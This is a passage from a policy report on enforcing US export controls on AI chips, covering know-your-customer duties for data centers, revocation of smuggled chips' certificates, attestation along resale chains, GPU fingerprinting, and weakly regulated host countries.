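The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center imports chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved. The requirement applies whether or not the current owner had any part in the original export. A provider therefore has to keep checking its customers after the chips arrive.

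Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can block further chip shipments to a data center in Jakarta, even though it can't easily shut the data center down.

Some uses remain exempt, such as recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A provider that relies on this exemption needs to know both who its tenant is and what the tenant is doing. The use is harder to verify than the identity, because a tenant can switch the same GPUs from ranking shopping results to training a language model within a day.

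### Related rules and the Remote Access Security Act

Some KYC duties fall on Chinese companies. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licenses to sell certain chips to China, including the H200. Since January, BIS has judged applications case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A product's shipments to China and Macau also cannot exceed half its shipments to US customers.

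BIS has few ways to find out how rigorously a company in Shanghai screens its tenants. Another condition, that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before export, could be more useful for a revocation scheme. The laboratory could record the chips' device identity certificates during testing, so that if any chips later disappeared, the maker would know which certificates to revoke. BIS does not appear to require such a record.

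In May 2026 the agency settled a question about who may buy chips. Under guidance from BIS (2026), a company with a parent headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country needs a license for advanced chips even if the company itself is elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the requirement to November 2023. The doubt arose because BIS moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, and announced four months later that it would not enforce that scheme, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts. Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

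The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over cloud rentals. The bill would redefine exports to include remote access to computing power, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. If BIS then wrote rules under it, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a license, and could face civil or criminal penalties if they didn't. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

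The Act would matter most for data centers inside the United States. A company that buys and uses chips in Texas has exported nothing, so section 744.24 does not appear to apply even if its tenant is in Shanghai. The Act would also strengthen BIS's position in a court challenge to the November rule. Morrison Foerster already calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

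| Measure | What somebody must find out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft rule of January 2024** | Who an American cloud's foreign customers are | No final rule |
| **H200 policy of January 2026** | Who uses the chips remotely from a Chinese buyer's data center | In force |
| **Guidance of May 2026** | Whether a chip buyer has a Chinese parent | In force |
| **Section 744.24** | Where the customers of an overseas data center have their headquarters | In force since 19 November |
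| **Remote Access Security Act** | Whether a cloud customer needs a license, if BIS writes the rules | Passed the House |
| **Revocation check** | Whether the maker has revoked a chip | No legal duty |

### Cases that only one check would catch

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, which it used to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report for this case. A month later, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

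A chip check would have found nothing wrong in either case. The chips were at their documented locations, their owners were entitled to have them, and Nvidia would have had no reason to revoke the chips' certificates. Tan, writing six months before the new rule, described such rentals as "perfectly legal".

A KYC check, by contrast, would have identified both tenants quickly, since neither appears to have hidden its name. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, they came to about 83 million TPP, seven times the new threshold. Tencent's came to 540 million, 45 times the threshold. If the rentals continue, both data centers will need licenses by February. BIS also reviews these applications case by case, so it may grant them.

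KYC is much less useful when the problem lies with the chip seller. Suppose a neocloud in Poland buys 400 used B300s from a dealer during the resale wave of November 2026. Smugglers had taken 80 of them from a shipment to a licensed buyer in Malaysia. The neocloud rents all 400 to European hospitals and universities and correctly identifies every customer. Only a check on the chips, or a very careful check on the dealer, would reveal that 80 were diverted.

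No such case is publicly known, although hardly anybody has looked for one. Journalists and researchers found the INF Tech and Tencent rentals because they were following Chinese AI companies, and nobody has the same reason to investigate a hospital's cloud provider.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to more than twice as much computing power through rentals abroad as through smuggled chips. KYC would therefore catch far more restricted use at a provider outside China than a chip check would. But the chip check costs so little to add that it would be worthwhile even if it didn't catch much.

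Both checks miss a lawful chip rented by a well-disguised front company, and a smuggled chip that nobody has yet reported missing.

### When a revocation becomes knowledge

General Prohibition Ten, a BIS rule, bans knowingly dealing in unlawfully exported goods, including selling, lending, financing, transporting or disposing of them. The ban still applies after the goods change hands, so it can cover a foreign company that has never dealt directly with an American one.

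BIS has already applied this prohibition to the use of AI chips. In May 2025 it warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, risked violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS reasoned that Huawei's chips were probably made in breach of US rules, so anyone who used them might be using unlawfully obtained goods. A cloud provider that runs smuggled Nvidia chips is in a similar position, and the violation is easier to explain.

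A revocation notice could supply the knowledge that the ban requires. How much it would prove depends on what it contained and who sent it. No known court ruling or published BIS decision addresses the question, so the assessments in this table are the author's own.

| What the provider receives | What it can reasonably conclude | Could it still claim ignorance? |
|---|---|---|
| **"Revoked", with no reason** | The key may have leaked, or the chip may be diverted | Yes, if it promptly asks Nvidia why |
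| **"Revoked", with a reason code that Nvidia uses only for diversion** | The chip was very likely exported or transferred unlawfully | Probably not, unless it has good evidence of a mistake |
| **A letter from BIS that lists the chip's serial number** | The government believes the chip was diverted | Almost certainly not |

If a chip maker revoked certificates over smuggling without giving the reason, honest providers would be unsure of their duties and dishonest ones would have an excuse. The revocation notice should identify the chip, state that the maker believes it was diverted, and explain how to challenge the finding. A provider with a valid license on file for that specific chip would have good grounds to dispute the notice.

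The provider usually couldn't defend itself by showing that only a junior engineer had seen the result. US law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. If a monitoring script wrote "revoked" in a log every morning for six months, prosecutors could use the log to show that the company had six months in which to act. Rent earned before the first notice carries much less legal risk, because the prohibition depends on what the provider knew at the time.

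General Prohibition Ten forbids so many dealings that even a provider acting responsibly can break it. The sensible response to a smuggled chip is to switch it off and keep it as evidence, but the rule forbids storing it. It also forbids shipping the chip back to the dealer or scrapping it. Even taking a day or two to move tenants off the chip means continuing to use it, which is forbidden too.

BIS can solve this, because its rules let a company that has reported a violation ask permission for dealings that would otherwise be unlawful. But applying separately for every server would be slow. If chips were ever revoked for smuggling, BIS could publish a standing permission for any provider to finish moving its tenants off a revoked chip within, say, 72 hours, and then store the chip, switched off, until BIS replied. Without that permission, a company lawyer might reasonably advise against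 running the check.

The ban on financing matters to lenders, who are already nervous about export rules. According to Faisal, citing Bloomberg, the November rule has delayed or complicated four loans worth $7.8 billion to Asian data center companies. Citigroup and JPMorgan wrote a clause into the largest loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls, and a breach could let them declare a default. Banks want such clauses because they are concerned about who rents the servers, but the same wording could cover revoked chips.

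### Whether providers would prefer not to look

If finding a revoked chip gives a provider knowledge in the legal sense, the provider might decide it is safer not to check. BIS has long warned exporters against this. Its KYC guidance tells them not to cut themselves off from information that reaches them in the normal course of business, and treats a policy of avoiding bad news as a reason for a heavier penalty.

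Under the same guidance, however, an exporter generally has no duty to investigate what a customer tells it when there are no warning signs. If a provider bought its servers at the normal price from an authorized dealer but never queried Nvidia's status server, BIS would struggle to show from that omission alone that the provider was avoiding the facts.

The financial incentive is easy to work out. Let *q* be the chance that the maker has revoked a batch of chips, *R* the yearly rent from them, *p* the yearly chance of being caught with them, and *L* the loss if caught without having checked. A provider that checks, and refuses whatever is revoked, loses *q* × *R* on average. One that doesn't check loses *q* × *p* × *L*. Since *q* appears in both, it cancels, and checking pays when

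*p* × *L* > *R*.

This is the same test that decides whether a provider would refuse a chip it knew to be revoked, except that *L* may be smaller for a provider that can claim ignorance. Suppose that 1,000 B300s earn $50 million a year and the chance of being caught is 5% a year. If being caught knowingly hosting them would cost the provider $1.5 billion, the expected loss is $75 million a year, so it would refuse. If ignorance cut the loss to $500 million, the expected loss would be $25 million a year, and the provider would do better not to check the chips.

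So the worry is justified for providers that would obey a notice but would rather not receive one. Scrupulous providers will check anyway, and smugglers, who won't check, would have ignored the result.

The calculation also assumes that the provider has already paid for the chips. Checking before paying is plainly worthwhile, because the provider can reject servers with revoked chips. If a $50 million batch has a 2% chance of being revoked, a check on delivery saves an average of $1 million and costs almost nothing. Providers are most tempted not to check fleets they bought before anyone thought of checking.

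Banks were also tempted not to look, so governments made failing to look an offense. A bank has to run a monitoring program whether or not it suspects anybody. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion, largely because its program had failed. A similar duty for data centers would raise *L* for a provider that never checked its chips, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what the provider had guessed about them.

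A gentler method is for Nvidia to notify the registered owners of revoked chips, who would then learn of the problem without asking, though grey-market buyers wouldn't be registered. Its plan to require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the United States could also help if the tool displayed each chip's revocation status. Providers would then see the status in the normal course of business, and one that switched the tool off would have to explain why. BIS's penalty guidelines already cut the starting point for a fine by about half when a company reports its own violation. For old fleets, the agency could go further by promising not to punish a provider that checked every chip by a certain date and reported what it found.

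### One combined procedure

A provider checks a customer when it signs up and when its ownership changes, but should check its own chips daily. The two checks connect when the provider's software assigns particular chips to a particular customer. The following procedure is the author's own illustration and assumes that makers have begun to revoke certificates over smuggling.

1. **Identity.** The provider verifies the customer's legal name, address and registration, and makes sure that the payment comes from the same company.
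2. **Ownership.** It traces the owners up to the ultimate parent and records where that parent has its headquarters. If the customer won't disclose its owners, the provider declines the order.
3. **Chip status.** Before assigning any chips, it confirms that each has a recent "good" answer from the maker. It sets aside any chip that the maker has revoked, whoever the customer is.
4. **Threshold.** It adds up the TPP of all chips assigned to customers headquartered in China and the other listed countries, across linked sites. If the total would pass 12,000,000, it waits for a license.
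5. **Record.** It saves the customer's file number, the certificates of the assigned chips, the signed status answers, and the start and end times. Five years is the usual period for keeping export records.
6. **Report.** It tells BIS and the maker about any chip revoked for diversion, and applies to BIS if the customer needs a license.

Suppose a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur receives an order from a Singaporean software company for 500 H100s and 150 B200s. The company's registration is genuine, but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The H100s total 7.9 million TPP and the B200s 5.4 million. Each group is below the threshold, but the combined 13.3 million exceeds it, so the neocloud needs a license. The status check also shows that the maker has revoked eight of the H100s, all in one server, so the neocloud switches that server off and reports it.

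The total is still above 13 million without those eight chips, so the customer still needs a license. That license wouldn't make the eight chips lawful, so the neocloud has to resolve the two problems separately.

Joining the records has some advantages over running the checks separately. Attestation proves which model each chip is, so an inspector can recalculate the TPP without relying on the provider's inventory. An inspector could also choose 20 customers at random and ask for the signed answers from the chips those customers used on a given day. If a provider claimed to have 2,000 GPUs serving European customers but could produce answers from only 1,200, the other 800 might be in China. Such shortfalls would help expose clouds that serve as fronts for smugglers, one of the two routes CNAS modeled.

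A provider could still leave chips out of its records. To find them, the inspector would have to compare the provider's power bill with its declared fleet, or walk through the building and count the chips.

### Objections to joining the checks

Cost is the most common complaint about customer vetting. Tan notes that providers would bear most of the burden, raising their costs and reducing their revenue. The burden is small for large customers. Assuming a thorough ownership check costs $5,000, it would be less than 0.05% of what a customer near the threshold pays for B300s in a year, but it would be absurd for a student who rents one GPU for an evening. A provider can reasonably ask small customers only for a verified name and payment method, and save the ownership search for those that approach a meaningful fraction of the threshold. The cost of the chip check does not depend on who the customers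 are.

Privacy is a more serious concern. Cloud providers generally don't monitor what their customers run, although Tan points out that they could. Identity checks and chip checks don't require them to start, since both can work without access to the customer's data. But the combined record shows which customer used which machines and when, which might be valuable to a competitor or a spy. The provider could keep the customer file and the chip log in separate systems, and join them only for an inspection or after a revocation. Nvidia needs to see the chip's certificate but not the customer's name, which matters because Nvidia invests in some of its customers' rivals.

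Shell companies are the best argument against relying on KYC. A Chinese AI company can rent through a Singapore firm with a local director, hide its location with a VPN, and divide its work among several clouds. Ownership checks will catch careless attempts and make the others slower and more expensive, but a well-funded expert will sometimes succeed. A chip check helps only if the shell company has also supplied or is renting diverted hardware. It then works even if the paperwork is convincing, because it doesn't depend on who the tenant claims to be.

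BIS may also have too few people to handle the results. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched by its work on hardware exports. BIS also has to enforce the November rule, which it announced as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

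License applications for Chinese tenants will probably take most of the agency's time, because each needs individual judgment. Reports of revoked chips should add much less work. If checks reached about 3,700 diverted chips, the middle case in the earlier estimate of coverage, those chips would fill about 460 eight-GPU servers. Many of those servers would share an invoice, so a few investigators could handle the cases. They would also start with the chip's identity, its last known location and the seller's name, which is more than most smuggling tips provide.

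The remaining worry is that customers and data centers will turn to Chinese suppliers. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports Alibaba's warning that the November rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad. The company has its own AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, and increased its capital spending by 60% in the July–September quarter. Tan says data centers in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, and might then adopt Chinese technical standards.

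For now, Chinese makers have few chips to spare for export, and BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips makes them a risky purchase for any company that also wants to buy from Nvidia. The objection becomes stronger over five or ten years, since China's output will grow and each new American condition gives buyers another reason to switch. It applies mainly to KYC, which drives away paying customers. A check on revoked chips puts almost no burden on an honest data center, as long as the list is accurate and the owner of a wrongly listed chip can get the error corrected quickly.

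## Resold capacity and who makes the check

A company that rents out its own chips can check them whenever it likes, but computing power often reaches its user through firms that don't own the hardware. The final user may then have a strong reason to check the chip but no access to it, while the owner, who has the best access, may have the least reason. Revoking certificates over smuggling is still hypothetical, so the methods below for passing such a check along a chain of sellers are illustrations, except where a named company already uses them for another purpose.

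### How computing power gets resold

Hyperscalers that run short of chips, such as Microsoft, lease them from neoclouds and sell the capacity under their own name. In July 2026, Nvidia also began promising to rent capacity in its partners' new AI data centers and to guarantee them a minimum revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

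Brokers find blocks of capacity for buyers who need them for months. One broker, Compute Exchange, draws on more than 100 providers. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that the company now also deals in second-hand chips, with requests ranging from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands. Compute Exchange matches buyers with "qualified suppliers" and helps with shipping. The announcement doesn't mention checking the chips' certificates, and the H100 and A100 are the hardest of Nvidia's recent data-center chips to check.

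Online marketplaces such as Vast.ai and io.net list machines that belong to many owners. Nvidia's own marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton, opened with tens of thousands of GPUs from CoreWeave, Nscale and other clouds, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft joined later (Constellation Research, *Nvidia adds AWS, Microsoft Azure to DGX Cloud Lepton marketplace*). According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia also expected other GPU marketplaces to join, so one marketplace could list machines whose details it has only from another.

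Tenants also resell capacity. A start-up that has reserved 1,000 GPUs for a year and needs only 600 can sublet the rest. More often, a tenant runs an AI model on the rented chips and sells access to the model, and its customers may not think of themselves as renting chips.

### A chain of four parties

Suppose a neocloud in Norway owns some H200s and offers them on a marketplace. A start-up in Berlin rents 64 of them, runs a medical language model on them, and sells a hospital in Lyon access to the model.

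| | What it can see of the chip | What it can see of the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Neocloud** | The invoice, the serial number, the certificate and a signed answer whenever it asks | Nothing |
| **Marketplace** | Whatever the neocloud reports, plus the results of any test the neocloud allows | Nothing |
| **Start-up** | Whatever its rented machine exposes, which may not include attestation | Its name, its payments and its use of the model |
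| **Hospital** | Nothing except the model's replies | Everything |

No party can directly see both the chip's status and the hospital's identity. For a complete check, the sellers between the neocloud and the hospital have to pass the chip's status toward the hospital and pass the hospital's identity back to satisfy know-your-customer rules. Each seller can lose, delay or invent this information.

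### Contract clauses that bind each supplier

A buyer can require the check in its contract. The supplier would promise to query the maker about every chip each day, keep the maker's signed answers, replace revoked chips within a few days, and impose the same terms on its own suppliers. Lawyers call this last promise a *flow-down clause*, and it passes the duties from one contract to the next until they reach the company that owns the hardware.

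Contract terms can pass quickly along a resale chain, as did the ban on Chinese tenants that Stan reported in November 2026. But the sellers behind that ban had leverage because they could withhold scarce chips. A start-up that rents 64 GPUs through a website accepts the marketplace's standard terms and cannot add its own.

The clause also weakens with every extra seller. If each contract has a probability *c* of carrying the clause and the supplier honoring it, and a chain has *n* contracts, the check survives the whole chain with probability

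*P* = *c*ⁿ,

assuming that the contracts are independent. There are three contracts between the neocloud and the hospital. If *c* is 80%, the check survives about half the time, and two more brokers would cut that to a third. A hyperscaler that leases directly from the owner has only one contract to worry about.

A broken promise gives the buyer a claim for damages, which is worth little against a shell company. The buyer can protect itself better by paying monthly and making each payment conditional on recent status answers.

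Suppliers may also resist, depending on what the clause controls. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had told some partner clouds to lease only to customers Nvidia approved, the partners were irritated, and people inside Nvidia worried about antitrust law. Nvidia denied the report's claim that it had put deals on hold. A clause about revoked chips should be easier to accept, because it leaves the neocloud free to choose its customers.

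Nvidia has other contracts that could include the clause. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia guaranteeing small cloud providers' financing in return for a share of their future revenue. A provider in such a deal presumably has to report its rental income to Nvidia already, so a monthly report on its chips would add little work. But Nvidia would lose its share of the rent from any chip it revoked, which gives it another reason to be lenient.

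### Tests before listing

A marketplace could instead attest every machine before listing it. One test per machine would then protect all its later tenants, including those who don't know about certificates.

The marketplace also loses less by refusing than the owner does. A B300 earns its owner about $50,000 a year at late-November prices. Assuming the marketplace takes a 15% commission, delisting the chip costs it $7,500 a year, so a much smaller chance of being caught is enough to make refusal worthwhile.

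One problem is that the owner has to allow the test and, for an H100 or H200, switch on confidential mode. If the marketplace bans every machine it can't test, including those with older chips and gaming cards, it loses much of its cheap stock. If it admits them, the owner of a revoked H100 can avoid the test by leaving confidential mode off. A marketplace could reasonably accept old gaming cards without a test but require one for any model that supports it.

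A test run before listing also goes out of date, so the marketplace should repeat it at the start of each rental and check the certificate's status daily, as a provider would for its own chips.

An owner who fails the test can try another marketplace. Marketplaces could share the certificates they have refused, but any marketplace that checked a revoked certificate would see the revocation without that help. Sharing would mostly help against owners caught swapping machines.

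### A signed report for the tenant

The seller could also give the tenant the evidence itself: the chip's signed response to a random number the tenant chose, and the maker's signed statement that the chip's certificate is still valid. The tenant can verify both signatures, so it doesn't have to trust the marketplace between them to know the evidence is genuine.

Companies already exchange reports like this for other reasons. Intel's attestation service can check a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs together and issue a signed token with the result. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* describes a system in which several organizations show each other their tokens before training a model together. Any participant can decline to join if it doesn't accept another's token.

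Brokers have a commercial reason to dislike the idea. A certificate permanently identifies one chip, so a tenant that collects certificates could later recognize the same machines when their owner offers them directly at a lower price. Instead, the broker could ask an independent verifier to sign a summary stating, for example, that all 64 chips were good at noon. The tenant would then have to trust the verifier, but would still not have to trust the broker.

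The report is also awkward for the hospital at the end of the chain. Its question to the model might take two seconds to answer and could go to any of the 64 chips. A new attestation takes about 30 seconds, which is far too long to repeat for every question, though it is only about 0.005% of a week of training on the same chips. Customers who buy replies from a model would have to settle for a daily report on the whole pool.

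A signed report alone shows that a genuine chip answered a challenge, but not that the same chip is processing the tenant's data. Confidential mode ties the report to the workload by encrypting the link between the protected virtual machine and the GPU it has attested. In ordinary mode, the tenant may have to rely on the seller's word that the chip is the same.

### What marketplaces do now

io.net offers the clearest documented check of revocation status. Customers who rent its confidential H200 machines can install Nvidia's attestation software in two or three minutes and run it in about 30 seconds. The software asks Nvidia's OCSP server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. io.net recommends a daily check before sensitive work, and another after every reboot, update or migration. If the check fails, the customer should process no sensitive data and contact support.

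The customer makes this check, and can skip it and still get a working machine. The reasons io.net lists for a failed check include misconfiguration, network trouble and a possible security problem, but not smuggling.

Some smaller networks require a check. In Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace*, the protected processor attests the GPU before requesting the tenant's secret keys, and the machine doesn't start if attestation fails. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* requires attestation to join its network for running AI models, and accepts only H100s or newer GPUs. NEAR AI advertises attestation for every job. If these companies kept Nvidia's default policy, which accepts only a "good" status, they already reject revoked chips, whatever the reason for revocation.

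Elsewhere, attestation is an optional extra. Vast.ai promotes it for confidential H100s in *Absolute Security with NVIDIA Confidential Computing*. Akash, a marketplace for many independent providers, still planned to test and document the necessary settings when it wrote *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*. Large clouds offer attestation on few machines. Google Cloud limits Confidential GKE Nodes for GPU workloads to one machine type with a single H100, according to *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*.

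Nvidia's own marketplace, Lepton, could make the most thorough check because Nvidia issues the certificates. Lepton gives cloud providers tools to monitor their GPUs and diagnose faults, according to Jon Peddie Research, but Nvidia doesn't appear to advertise a revocation check as a condition of listing. Lepton would be an easy place to start, but most of the clouds named on it are large and buy directly from Nvidia, so the check would probably find few diverted chips there.

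The networks that require a check have customers who pay extra for proof that nobody can read their data, and a revoked certificate would undermine that proof. Marketplaces that compete on price have no similar reason to require a check.

### What a tenant can check alone

A tenant with an H100, H200 or B200 in confidential-computing mode can run attestation itself and query Nvidia directly. The seller can block the query but cannot forge Nvidia's signature on the answer. This is the strongest check available to a tenant, and it requires no cooperation from the seller beyond providing a machine in that mode.

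Many tenants don't get such a machine. On a cheap marketplace they typically rent a *container*, a walled-off share of a computer with no access to the GPU's certificates or firmware. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recognize a chip by its behavior.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) treats the provider or reseller as the possible cheat. Its method needs only permission to run an ordinary program. A GPU contains dozens or hundreds of small processors that share its memory, and a processor farther from a piece of memory waits slightly longer to read it. The program times how long every processor takes to read from many memory locations. The resulting map of delays serves as the chip's fingerprint.

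Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs from three generations. The typical reading on one of them, an RTX 5090 gaming card, varied by only 0.09 clock cycles over six hours at full load. A classifier distinguished that card's processors from those of an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. The two cards are different products with different numbers of processors, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, and they don't claim that it does.

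A companion study, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), does test that, but on only two L40s, at least one of them rented through Vast.ai. Their average cache delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. But the pattern of delays across each chip's 142 processors differed, with a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same pattern. A classifier told the two chips apart every time.

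The best evidence comes from a different method, which Tee and Happel (2026) tested in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They rented 24 H200s through Vast.ai and made each chip's processors race to update a shared counter. The order in which the processors reached the counter formed the chip's fingerprint. A random starting number changes the race each time, so a seller can't replay an old result. Across 480 runs of about three seconds each, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run and 100% from the better match of two runs.

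Twenty-four chips are still far fewer than a revocation list would hold. If a tenant compares its chip with *M* fingerprints on a list, and any two different chips match by accident with probability *f*, the expected number of false matches is

*E* = *M* × *f*.

If the list held 140,000 smuggled chips and one comparison in 10,000 produced an accidental match, each lawful chip would match about 14 smuggled ones. The 24 H200s form only 276 pairs, too few to show that accidental matches are even that rare. Tee and Happel also haven't established whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and temperature changes.

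Somebody would also have to record the fingerprints before the chips disappeared. Tee and Happel suggest doing so before sale, but that would not cover chips already in circulation. Fingerprints are more useful today for checking whether a chip is still the same one. A tenant could record a chip's fingerprint on the first day of a rental and repeat the test later to see whether the seller had switched machines. That takes a single comparison, so rare accidental matches matter much less.

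*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences to identify a GPU's model, though not the individual chip. This test would expose a seller who charged for an H200 but supplied a cheaper GPU. A tenant can also estimate the machine's location from network delays. Using 169 network probes around the world, Alpay and Alpay placed a B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out 11 false locations. With fewer probes nearby, they could place a V100 only to within 270 kilometers.

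None of these tests can connect a chip to a missing shipment, which still takes the maker's records.

### Proof of Cloud

A tenant who relies on attestation also has to trust whoever has physical access to the server. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with that access and about $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys from servers with Intel processors and forge their attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes the attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of tampering, so how far a tenant can trust a report depends on the security of the building that houses the server, and the report doesn't identify that building.

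Proof of Cloud is meant to fill that gap by tying a machine's hardware identity to a known data center. The term covers several designs. Rezabek's *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the report from a protected virtual machine to a security chip on the same server, and tests the idea on Google Cloud. An alliance of mostly blockchain companies (members listed in iExec's *Proof of Cloud*) keeps a shared database of approved machines. The alliance relies on people to verify that a particular provider controls a particular server. At its first ceremony, it approved five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025).

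The alliance's software already does for processors much of what a revocation scheme would do for diverted GPUs. According to Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*, the server extracts the processor's identity from a signed report and checks it against lists of approved and revoked machines. If a machine is on both lists, the server refuses it and returns the date of revocation. Phala, an alliance member, says this makes it possible to revoke compromised or moved hardware.

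The scheme is a useful precedent because a diverted server has also been moved. But it covers Intel and AMD processors rather than GPUs, and a smuggler can move the GPUs from one server to another.

The Ritual engineer mainly objects that only the human witnesses are in operation and that visiting machines one by one doesn't scale. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs fills 12,500 eight-GPU servers, and a team inspecting 50 servers a day would need 250 working days. The engineer also objects that the public can't search the register. The alliance's server now returns yes or no for a machine that submits a report, but outsiders still can't use it to audit the whole list.

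*Dear Proof Of Cloud team*, a complaint from a user, argues that the companies keeping the list have a conflict of interest. Several of them sell services on approved machines. A chipmaker that both revoked chips and invested in clouds would face the same objection.

Even supporters accept that the evidence goes out of date. *Mind the Gap*, by the blockchain research company Flashbots, calls these systems "a supply chain snapshot". A stolen server can keep passing the check until its endorsement expires or somebody notices the theft and revokes the endorsement. A register of GPUs would have the same weakness, and smugglers could rent out the chips until then.

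Flashbots reports that Google publishes a register where anyone can look up a processor's identity and see whether the machine belongs to Google, so no witnesses need to visit. Neoclouds could publish similar registers of their GPUs. A tenant renting through a marketplace could then check whether the chip belonged to the cloud named in the listing, though a neocloud that had bought smuggled chips could register those too.

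### Which tenants would refuse a revoked chip

The tenant's interest depends on why the maker revoked the chip. The table gives the author's estimate of how different tenants would react if they knew.

| Tenant | The chip's key may have leaked | The chip was smuggled, but its key is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital or bank with confidential data** | Refuses | Probably refuses |
| **American AI lab or government contractor** | Refuses | Refuses |
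| **Company with a year-long reservation** | Depends on its data | Wants a replacement |
| **Student or small start-up** | Probably stays | Probably stays |
| **Chinese company that lawful clouds turn away** | Probably stays | Stays |

Hospitals and banks have the clearest legal reason to refuse a chip whose key may have leaked, because privacy law generally holds them responsible for protecting the data they send to a supplier. NEAR AI aims its marketplace at health records, personal data and classified work for this reason. Hospitals and banks have a weaker reason to refuse a smuggled chip whose key is safe, but their compliance departments would probably refuse it anyway to avoid having to explain it later.

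An American AI lab or a defense contractor has more to lose from the smuggling itself. The law doesn't appear to settle whether a tenant who rents a smuggled chip remotely is "using" it under General Prohibition Ten, but a large company wouldn't want to be the test case. These tenants also buy enough capacity that a provider will give them a status report if they demand one.

A company making a long reservation would want the check done before signing, even if it had no interest in export policy. If it has paid in advance for a year on 512 GPUs and the authorities seize some of them in March, it loses computing time and perhaps its money.

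Most small tenants would gain nothing by refusing revoked chips. A smuggled H100 runs a student's experiment as fast as a lawful one and may be cheaper. A student who rents one for ten hours at $3 an hour spends $30 and is unlikely to read a certificate first. If marketplaces leave the check to these tenants, few will make it, so a marketplace that wants to keep revoked chips off its site has to test the machines itself.

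Tenants that lawful clouds turn away may prefer sellers who don't check. Downing writes that Nvidia computing power is running short through both of China's routes to it, renting abroad and buying permitted cards. A company in that position would treat a revoked certificate as a minor defect and pay well for the chip.

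## Neoclouds in countries that enforce little

A Chinese AI company that lawful clouds turn away needs a cloud that doesn't check where its chips came from, and such a cloud is easiest to run in a country whose authorities don't check either. Revoking certificates over smuggling is still hypothetical, but the United States has already tried other ways to pressure clouds in such countries. The best-documented target is Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore.

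### What weak regulation means

Some countries have no rule on who may import or rent accelerators. Others have rules but few inspectors, so customs officers have little reason to open an outgoing crate of servers if its paperwork looks plausible. Some governments could enforce American export law but don't consider it their job. Malaysia's home minister said in May 2024 that the country recognizes only UN Security Council sanctions.

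Training and equipment can help a customs service that is short of inspectors, but they won't get a government to act against something it doesn't consider an offense. Such a government may still act if a shipment also breaks its own law. In 2025, for example, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case over servers, not with breaking US export rules.

This section covers Singapore only because breaching American export rules is not in itself a crime there. The country is strictly governed by almost any other standard.

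### Five host countries compared

| Country | Rules that bear on accelerators | Record |
|---|---|---|
| **Malaysia** | Since 14 July 2025, exporters need a permit to send US-made AI chips abroad, including chips in transit | The trade ministry was investigating possible re-exports in November 2026 |
| **Singapore** | A 2002 law controls sensitive exports but does not adopt other countries' unilateral controls | Fraud charges in February 2025; an inquiry into Megaspeed continues |
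| **Indonesia** | No comprehensive law on sensitive exports appears to be in force | Police raided a Megaspeed company in early 2026 at the FBI's request |
| **Thailand** | A 2019 law aims mainly at goods for weapons of mass destruction | No public prosecution over AI chips is known |
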